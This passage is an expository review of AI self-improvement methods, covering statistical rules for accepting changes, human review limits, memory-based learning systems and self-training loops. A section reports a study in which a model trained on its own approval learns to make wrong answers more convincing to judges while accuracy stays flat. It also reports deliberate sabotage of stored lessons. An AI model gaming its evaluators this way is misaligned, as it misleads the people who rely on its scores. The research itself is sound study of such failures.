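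A stricter rule rejects more useless changes, but also more good ones. *ScienceClaw* (2026) gives an example with two test tasks. A useless change has a 10 per cent chance of helping on each task and the same chance of hurting. A good change has a 50 per cent chance of helping on each task and a 10 per cent chance of hurting. If the rule is to keep any change that raises the score, the useless change passes 17 per cent of the time and the good one 65 per cent. If the rule requires improvement on both tasks, those figures drop to 1 per cent and 25 per cent.

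### Choosing among many changes with one test set

The calculation for five wins and no losses assumes that a team tested only one change. Suppose it instead tested many useless changes on the same 52 cases, and each switched five verdicts at random. Each change would have a 1 in 32 chance of gaining all five cases. The chance that at least one change did so would be 47 per cent among 20 changes and 96 per cent among 100. A team that reports only its best result can therefore easily match Argonne's gain without improving anything.

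A self-improving loop makes the problem worse because it builds on each winning change. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop tests 99 useless proposals and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. On average, it accepts 4.2 of them, and its score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations. If chance typically moved a score by two correct answers, the rise would be five correct answers. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, which they usually aren't when every proposal is tested on the same questions, so the figures are a reference point and may not match what happens in a real loop.

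Experiments have also found many false acceptances. Tran and colleagues tested 1,440 edits that changed nothing, and the "keep it if the score rose" rule accepted 43.3 per cent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a test in which small language models revised their own prompts using the same 40 questions throughout, where no real gain was possible. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

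ZayxShawn's remedy treats each proposal as a series of bets. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its total on each case whose result switches. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The system accepts the change if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. This limits the chance of accepting any one useless change to 5 per cent, but the system could still accept several in a run with a hundred useless proposals.

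Ordinary corrections for multiple tests also assume that nobody used the test set to design the proposals. An improver that sees which test questions the system failed can break this assumption by writing rules for exactly those questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called REUSE, which shows the improver only whether the system accepted a change, not scores or failed test questions. The improver can still study separate development data.

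With so little feedback, one can count everything the improver could have learned from the test set. Suppose it has made one proposal in each of eleven rounds and the system has accepted two. There are 55 ways to place two acceptances among eleven rounds. If everything else stays the same, each of these histories leads to one particular next proposal, so the test set can have steered the improver towards at most 55 different proposals. REUSE makes its standard strict enough to cover all of them. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ proposals per round, the error allowance for each comparison is

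$$\text{allowance} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1) \times (p+1)(p+2) \times K^{p+1} \times \binom{t-1}{p}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, usually 5 per cent. The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ shrink the shares fast enough that their sum never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the run lasts. The binomial coefficient at the end counts the ways to place the earlier acceptances, and the powers of $K$ account for the choice of proposals in each round. Sun and colleagues use half of $\alpha$ for the coin-toss test and half for estimating the size of the gain.

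With a set of 52 cases, the formula requires eight wins for a change with no losses in the first round, if there is a single proposal. By the twelfth round, after two acceptances, it requires 22. The Argonne program began with only 17 errors in its held-out cases, so no change could qualify by then. A set of that size is large enough to check a finished system, but too small to support a dozen successive choices with this guarantee.

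The Argonne team knew of the danger and says it didn't use held-out cases to propose or select changes. Yet it withdrew a later revision of the judge's instructions when agreement on evaluation cases fell from 72 to 66 per cent. One such decision reveals little about the cases, but a long series of them would turn the cases into training material.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a larger problem, in which a language model tuned a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes per round. With 2,000 test examples, the worst of the ordinary rules accepted 429 changes over 30 runs, and 89 of them (20.7 per cent) brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. REUSE accepted 97 changes, and all of them brought an improvement.

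The final programs were about equally good, however. REUSE improved accuracy by 7.02 percentage points, and a rule that kept the highest score in each round improved it by 7.04 despite 75 false acceptances. The real gains outweighed the mistakes in this task, but they might not where a bad change does more harm. REUSE also screened proposals on 20,000 development examples, and few expert teams have that much labelled data. In a follow-up, it used the test set only about four times per run. A variant that used the test set every round accepted about one change per run.

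### What approval protects against, and what it costs

A statistical test can show that a score rose, but someone has to decide whether the change is worth keeping. Argonne's new instruction stopped the chatbot from asking some necessary questions, along with about four times as many unnecessary ones. Whether to keep the instruction depends on how much harm a wrong assumption can do on a supercomputer. An expert may also know that a policy is about to change, or see that a rule works only because the test questions are unusual.

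Approval also prevents a program from publishing its own mistakes. At Argonne, a program drafts new documentation, but the people responsible for the documents must approve each change before it enters the chatbot's collection. By November 2026, no approved change had reached the deployed system. The reported repairs had therefore been tested only in offline experiments, and nobody yet knows how much they help users.

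Reviewing changes takes up experts' time and delays useful corrections, which have no effect until they are approved. Argonne needed four scientists to produce 150 labelled cases and still had to rely on a single opinion for most of them. ARIA, the payment-checking system, limits how many questions it asks its experts, but this also limits what it can learn from them.

AI is making changes easier to propose. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and approvals without any comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not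 rise, so less human review didn't produce an obvious increase in bad code, although developers only reverse a faulty change if somebody notices the fault.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 per cent became more lenient. They may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, but the pattern of their comments fits habituation better. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and shallow or missed reviews, and 62 per cent agree that reviewing has become less of an opportunity for mentoring. Less mentoring could eventually mean fewer good reviewers.

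*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their approval rates compare with later defects. These measures may keep reviewers attentive, but they don't give them more time. The company in the doubling study made up for limited reviewer time by raising the share of changes reviewed by AI from about 19 to 84 per cent and beginning to approve some changes automatically.

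Handing the choice to another model has its own problems. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, generated 100 sets of written instructions for agents that perform computer tasks. Picking the best set for each task would have raised the success rate by about three percentage points more than luck could explain, so some sets were better than others. Yet in a related test, language-model judges identified the better of two sets only 45 to 49 per cent of the time, and choosing by the score from a single trial did no better than chance. More trials would make the scores more reliable, and a statistical screen could then remove the weakest proposals before experts review them. But the screen needs test cases with trustworthy answers, and experts also have to supply those answers when no program can check them.

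## What can a system learn from its errors without an expert?

ARIA and the Argonne chatbot improve only as fast as experts can answer questions and check changes. A language model can also read the record of its own failed attempt, write down what it should have done, and consult the note next time. Unlike training a model on its own outputs, this leaves the weights fixed, so the system stores everything it learns in the harness, usually as text. The system doesn't need an expert to write the lesson, but it still needs some signal that the attempt failed.

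### From second attempts to general rules

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple method in which a model attempts a task and an evaluator judges the result. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The system keeps only the last one to three reflections because models at the time could read only a little text at once.

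In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug from desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then went to desk 2 and failed. In its reflection, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt. The game reports only success, so a hand-written rule counted an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

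Most of this is what Chen and colleagues call task-local correction, since a note about the lamp on desk 1 is useless in another room. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tried to extract lessons that would carry over to other tasks. An agent practises on training tasks, with retries. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for patterns in successes at different tasks. It keeps the lessons as a list of rules, which it can add to, edit, or vote up or down. A new rule starts with two points, gains one for each edit or upvote, loses one for each downvote, and is deleted at zero.

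The agent gets a single attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains all the rules and the records of its past successes on the most similar tasks. On ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 40 to 59 per cent. One rule was to consider an object's typical use when searching for it, and the agent began looking for pans on the stove instead of in drawers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, its success rate rose from 28 to 39 per cent.

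Much of the HotpotQA gain came from using a stronger model, GPT-4, to write the rules that GPT-3.5 used to answer the questions. When GPT-3.5 also wrote the rules, the success rate was only 32 per cent.

### Rewriting a prompt and keeping the best version

GEPA needs more outside help than Reflexion, because it requires a set of training tasks and a program that scores the answers. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the training tasks into one group for feedback and another for selection. Each round has four steps:

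1. GEPA runs an existing prompt on a few feedback tasks.
2. A model reads the record of the work, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few tasks.
4. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the new prompt to a pool and tests it on all the selection tasks.

GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one selection task, and favours prompts that lead on more tasks. If three prompts lead on six, three and one of ten tasks, it picks them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. A prompt that handles one unusual kind of task well can therefore be chosen even if another has a higher average. On four sets of tasks, this method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always revising the prompt with the highest average raised it to 54.9.

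One tested system answers questions using two searches. Its original prompt for the second search named only the inputs and the output. The revised prompt instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GEPA stores only the finished prompt, which is used for every task, so there is nothing to retrieve.

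GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 on six sets of held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, reached 48.9. It used 24,000 attempts per set, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning did better on one set, competition mathematics, where it scored 38 per cent and GEPA scored 32. GEPA used most of its attempts to score prompts and choose among them, so these results alone don't show how much of the gain came from reading the errors and how much from trying many prompts.

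### Adding to a playbook one line at a time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that a short prompt leaves out details an agent needs, such as the quirks of a particular tool. Their system, ACE, builds up a long "playbook" instead. It takes in the record of each attempt, along with whatever feedback is available, and divides the work into three roles. The same model can play all of them:

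- The Generator attempts the task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it.
- The Reflector studies the record and extracts lessons.
- The Curator turns the lessons into short new entries.

Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. Another step removes near-duplicates. ACE puts the playbook in the prompt, and the model picks out the entries that apply.

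Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. The average score of DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, rose from 42.4 to 59.4 with ACE and to 46.4 with GEPA. In a separate comparison of token use, ACE read 39 million tokens while learning from 90 training tasks, and GEPA read 204 million. ACE went through the tasks only once in that comparison, but up to five times to reach 59.4. With a single pass, it scored 56.8.

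The playbook also adds a running cost, because on later tasks the agent read more than twice as much text with it as without it. Much of that text is the same every time, and providers charge less for repeated text. In a test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut input costs by 83 per cent.

### Retrieving lessons from one similar task

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from past tasks without being given the correct answers. After each task, the model reads the record and judges whether it succeeded. It then writes up to three lessons, which are strategies if it judges the task a success and warnings if it judges it a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence summary and a few sentences of advice, and is kept in a searchable store. When a new task arrives, the system finds the past task whose wording is closest in meaning and adds only that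 task's lessons to the prompt.

In one example, a user of a shopping site wants the date of their first purchase. An agent without the memory gave the latest date in the "recent orders" table. An agent with a lesson from earlier work opened the full order history and found the first order.

On 684 web tasks, the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, while total token use grew by only 4.3 per cent. Judging the attempts and writing the lessons took extra tokens, but the agent offset about two fifths of them by using fewer tokens on the tasks themselves. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent.

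Learning from failures helped a little. On 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate rose from 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes alone to 49.7 per cent with lessons from failures added, or about six more tasks. The success rate of an older method that stores routines fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent when it also used failed attempts. A routine taken from a failed attempt may lead the agent to repeat the failure, whereas ReasoningBank has the model explain the failure first.

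### What the 2026 systems add

ACE's three roles follow a fixed procedure. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also revises the procedure for turning attempts into stored text. The system reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. The stored text ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so neither short prompts nor long playbooks seem best for every task.

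*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed the task scores. Its agents edit their own instructions, tools and code, guided by records of earlier editing sessions. For instance, if an edit failed because the agent had misremembered a file, a later version might add a routine that checks the file first. Two lines of agents went through ten generations each and shared their records.

The researchers then tested the final agents on 89 command-line tasks. With GPT-5.6 models, the original agent solved 39 and the two final agents solved 49 and 40. With DeepSeek V4 models, the original solved 58 and the final agents solved 65 and 64. The searches cost \$6.52 and \$4.03. Editing its own code gives an agent good practice for these tests, which also involve inspecting files, making changes and checking the results, but it would presumably be worse practice for diagnosing patients.

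It is less clear that the records caused the gains. On 120 programming tasks, the two final DeepSeek agents each solved 104, compared with 98 for the original. Agents that evolved without access to the records solved 99 and 102. The search was run only once under each condition, so a difference of two to five tasks could easily be chance.

### When nothing reveals the error

AI systems had trouble judging their own work before language models existed. EURISKO, a 1980s program, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

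Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from revising answers that were already right, its accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. The model could fix some of its mistakes but couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong.

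A little algebra shows how demanding this is. Let $a$ be the accuracy before the review, $f$ the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

The review helps only if $f/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy before the review, $f$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and $b$ is the share of right answers it breaks. At 95.5 per cent accuracy, the model must be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Even if it fixed every mistake, the review would help only if it broke fewer than 5 per cent of the right answers. At 76 per cent accuracy, the required ratio is only about three. As a model improves, it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break, so it also has to get better at judging its answers.

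A model can supply part of the missing signal by writing tests for its own code. With this method, Reflexion raised accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent on one set of Python problems but lowered it from 80 to 77 per cent on another. About 1 per cent of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong on the first set, compared with 16 per cent on the second, and the system submitted these faulty programs without another attempt. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, the model solved 30 in a single attempt, 26 with reflection but no tests, and 34 with both.

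The GPT-4 result is old and doesn't describe current models. More recently, Zhang and colleagues tested ACE both with and without the correct answers to the training tasks. The tasks included FiNER, in which the model labels items in financial reports with one of 139 categories, and Formula, in which it does financial calculations.

| Test | Model | No playbook | Playbook learned with correct answers | Playbook learned without them |
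|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| AppWorld (easier tasks only) | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |
| FiNER | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER | GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| Formula | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula | GPT-5.1 | 73.0 | 84.5 | 76.5 |

Having the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, because faulty code often produces an error message. On FiNER, where a wrong category produces no such message, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned almost nothing without the answers. Its score fell to 67.3 when it updated the playbook during the test, again without answers. GPT-5.1 gained in both settings, so a stronger model can learn something useful without the answers, but GPT-5.1 learned more on both financial tests when it had them. The SelfSearch agents of 2026 had no task scores either, but failed commands and their own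 checks revealed many of their mistakes.

### How stored lessons go bad

A system can lose good lessons by rewriting them. Zhang and colleagues followed an agent that rewrote its entire memory after every AppWorld task. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model achieved with no memory.

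That is a single dramatic case, but a controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. On the easier AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 when ACE rewrote the whole playbook each time, and 70.3 when ACE made small additions instead. Almost four fifths of the 17-point gain depended on leaving the existing entries alone.

Keeping everything causes a different problem, because irrelevant lessons can distract the model. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate was 49.7 per cent with lessons from only the most similar past task. It fell to 46.0 per cent with lessons from two tasks and 44.4 with four, still above the 39.0 per cent without any. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmful prompts, and found one that did more damage than most irrelevant lessons would by accident. After GEPA added trivia about honey and the Nile to the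 instructions, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics dropped from 76 to 10 per cent. In most responses, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

Other lessons are correct but too specific to help with new tasks. Ouyang and colleagues tested agents on 912 tasks from unfamiliar kinds of website. Stored routines reduced the share of correct steps from 31.9 to 30.1 per cent, while ReasoningBank's more general advice raised it to 36.6 per cent. With that advice, the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent. Adapting a lesson to a new task can help. ExpeL's rules for answering questions raised accuracy on a fact-checking test from 63 to 65 per cent after GPT-4 rewrote them for that test, and to 70 per cent when GPT-4 also saw a few fact-checking examples.

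Lessons can also transfer between models. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, close to the 65.2 that GEPA reached by working with GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

A wrong lesson, like an expert's wrong correction, can do harm each time the system uses it. When Zhao and colleagues also gave the agent's raw reflections to the model that wrote ExpeL's rules, success on HotpotQA fell from 39 to 29 per cent, which removed nearly all of ExpeL's gain. They suspect that some reflections contained invented details.

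ACE withstood deliberate sabotage better. In a test on FiNER, Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to write harmful lessons. Accuracy was 78.3 per cent with no sabotage, 76.1 with a harmful lesson every fifth step, and 66.7 with one at every step. Only the last figure was below the 70.7 per cent the model scored without a playbook. ReasoningBank also tolerated errors in judging success. Its model judged correctly only 72.7 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks, but results were similar with simulated judges that were between 70 and 90 per cent accurate.

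But the simulated judges made their errors at random. A model that misunderstands a financial category will probably make the same mistake when it does the task, judges the result and writes the lesson. Each new case could add another entry supporting the mistake. ACE's counts of helpful and harmful entries offer limited protection, because the same model produces them. A person reading the playbook could find and delete the bad entries, but the system would again depend on an expert.

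## What happens when the lessons are trained into the model?

The usual way to train lessons into a model's weights is to have the model generate many answers, keep the ones a verifier accepts, train the model on those, and repeat.

Suppose the expenses assistant writes 100 practice answers and gets 20 right. A verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so 18 right and 24 wrong answers pass. About 43 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and a model that learned to imitate them perfectly would also be right 43 per cent of the time. Each round triples the ratio of right to wrong answers, so two more rounds would raise accuracy to 69 and then 87 per cent.

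This calculation assumes that the verifier makes its mistakes at random. If it always gives the same answer the same verdict, the 24 wrong answers that passed once will pass again. The second round filters out nothing, and accuracy stays at 43 per cent. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these extremes.

### Training on the answers that pass

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used this recipe in *STaR* (2022) to teach GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, to reason about everyday situations. They had multiple-choice questions and an answer key, but almost no worked explanations. The model wrote some reasoning followed by an answer, and the system kept the reasoning if the answer was right. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model:

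$$M_n = \text{train}(M_0,\ D_n)$$

Here $M_0$ is the original model and $D_n$ is the set of accepted examples written by the previous round's model, $M_{n-1}$.

The basic recipe discards failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from questions it never solves, and progress stops when it solves no new ones. STaR shows the model the correct answer to each failed question and asks it for reasoning that leads to that answer. If the reasoning does, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint. This step raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent. GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent before training and 60.0 per cent when trained on the answers alone.

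On sums of up to five digits, GPT-J went from almost complete failure to 89.5 per cent accuracy after 16 rounds of training. On school word problems, dozens of rounds raised its accuracy only from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent. Checking answers against a key also lets some bad reasoning through, because a guess among five options is right one time in five.

### Problems the model sets itself

An answer key limits the loop to questions that people have already written. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues have one model both set and solve programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits several examples. Python also checks the answers.

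The model earns a reward for setting a good puzzle. If it solves a share $s$ of its attempts at the puzzle, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Trivial and impossible puzzles therefore earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues say they want to favour moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for puzzles the model rarely solves. One solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. For solving a puzzle, the model earns 1. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The strength of each adjustment depends on

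$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of rewards for the same role and type of puzzle.

The only example the system received was a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Larger models gained more, with overall increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. "Zero data" refers only to the practice problems, since all these models had already learned from human text and code. Self-set practice was not always better than practice on human-written problems. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points from self-set problems and 4.5 from human-written mathematics problems.

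Python can check only programs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the idea to questions that require searching for information, with an outside search environment supplying the evidence. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dispense with outside checks altogether. A "Challenger" writes mathematics questions and a "Solver", which starts as a copy of the same model, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the official one, and the Solver earns a reward for matching it. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

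$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full reward of 1, and one on which eight agree earns 0.4. The system generates 8,000 questions per round and trains the Solver only on those where three to seven answers agree.

The questions the model could learn the most from therefore also have the least reliable labels. If four answers share a mistake and three are correct, training rewards the mistake because it is in the majority. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because its labels come from running code in Python, so they don't depend on which answer the model gives most often.

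Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 42.6 to between 49 and 50, but further rounds lowered it. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round.

### Rewarding a model for teaching itself well

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, train a model to write better training material. Their system, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks for a list of statements that follow from it. It then trains a copy of the model on the list and tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage:

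$$\theta' = \text{train}(\theta,\ E), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ scores better than } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $E$ is the material the model wrote. In an outer loop, the model trains on the examples of $E$ that earned a reward, so it becomes more likely to write useful material for the next passage. In the passage experiment, only the best of several candidates earned the reward.

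Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, and SEAL's material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. In a second experiment, the model chose how to rotate, flip or otherwise change the examples in a visual puzzle, and how fast to train on them. These choices led to a correct solution in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 (20 per cent) before the model was trained to make them. But the attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a good choice of settings could solve them.

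SEAL comes closer than the other systems here to improving a model's ability to improve itself, because it rewards the model for a useful update rather than a right answer. But the model that learns to write the training material also trains on it, so SEAL doesn't fully separate the improver from the model being improved. A swap test would do this by giving the early and late improvers the same model to train. SEAL's update procedure also stays fixed. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains, the model chooses only the data and the training settings.

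### How far can a model's own judgement take it?

Unlike SEAL, self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, don't need questions with known answers, because the model scores its own answers and learns to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. This can work, but *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) warns that it can reinforce the model's biases as a judge.

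Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model stands to gain from judging its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

where $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J$ is the average score. In the expenses example, the gap is 43 minus 20, or 23 points. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model, which can gain only if its judgement contains information that its answers don't already reflect. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero.

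When Song and colleagues ran the loop on school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion weights as in models with 72 billion. Part of the smaller models' first-round gain came from learning to write answers in the required format, which raised their scores without improving their mathematics.

On trivia questions there was hardly any gap. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 per cent correctly, and filtering its answers added less than a percentage point. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check the date either. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models gained, even though checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and about 26 per cent of the solutions it accepted were right. Smaller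 models couldn't check their solutions reliably.

Current models may be able to run for more rounds. For some methods of judging, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, was larger in models trained with more computing power. But when Song and colleagues paired different models as judge and answerer, the gap grew with a better judge and shrank with a better answerer.

Chu and colleagues therefore train the judge as well, so that it keeps up with the model it assesses. Their system, J-Zero, keeps R-Zero's Challenger and Solver and adds a ready-made model as the judge, which scores answers. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In others, an answer that combines solutions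 to smaller subtasks counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

These assumptions were only partly right. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside judge, agreed with 88 per cent of the Solver-Challenger labels at first and about 66 per cent later. It agreed with only 21 per cent of the subtask labels in the first round, but 70 to 80 per cent late in training. The Solver had to become good at subtasks before dividing the work helped.

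The table compares average scores for Qwen3-4B at each method's best round.

| Training method | Eleven tests with checkable answers | Three open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero peaked after two rounds in this comparison, while J-Zero was still improving after ten, when training ended. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept pace with the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. Training the judge prolonged the gains, but the fixed-judge version still achieved most of the improvement on the checkable tests.

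Some caution is necessary because Chu and colleagues chose the best round using the same tests they report. This weakness is common, as Chen and colleagues found that only 60 per cent of 90 studies of recursive self-improvement tested their systems on tasks not used for selection. Only 22 per cent audited two or more reruns of the whole loop. Language models also grade the open-ended tests, so J-Zero may have partly learned to write answers that such models score highly.

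### More convincing, but no more correct

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a clear example of a model learning to get its answers accepted without getting more of them right. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. A hidden check compared the answers with the correct ones but played no part in the training. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 per cent of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72 per cent, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

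The wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou also had the original, unchanged judge assess them, so greater leniency can't explain why the share it accepted rose from 65 to 89 per cent. Other models also accepted them. Gemma-3-12B passed 92 per cent, up from 76, and a panel of three models from different companies unanimously passed more than half. When training rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate barely moved and accuracy rose by three points.

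The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. A judge can't pass more than 100 per cent of answers, so its pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most

$$1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at about 84 per cent accuracy, and the pass rate exceeded the true accuracy by only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers, but the model gave far fewer of them.

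One remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before it assesses the model's. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers. When merely told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72 per cent, presumably because it was following the model's answer. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. This judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, but a weaker judge of computer programs did slightly worse when it wrote its own solution first. The remedy also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays. In training, a stricter version that hid the model's answer from the judge prevented the false progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

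### Does training on its own output make a model degenerate?

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how models trained on other models' output can lose rare kinds of content, a process they called model collapse. A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any bad judgement. Suppose a model gives various answers to a question, and each round of training makes it reproduce exactly the frequencies in a sample of $n$ of its own answers. If $V$ is the chance that two of its answers differ, then on average

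$$V_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)V$$

With ten answers per round, variety halves in about seven rounds. Rare answers are the most likely to disappear. An answer that the model gives 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of ten, and once absent it never returns.

The usual remedy is to keep the original data in the training set. If those data always have a weight of 10 per cent in this example, variety falls at first but settles at about 70 per cent of its starting level, because they keep reintroducing the lost answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to R-Zero by showing the Challenger some human-written examples and training the Solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. R-Zero itself already penalises repetitive questions, and removing that penalty lowered the average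 mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

Hector Zenil argued more generally in 2026 that closed self-training must degenerate. The calculation supports this if "closed" means that the model learns only from samples of its own output. A loop with an outside verifier isn't closed in this sense, even if the model writes all the training data. The verifier's verdicts add information because they depend on something outside the model. STaR gets this information from an answer key, Absolute Zero from Python, and SEAL from questions with known answers.

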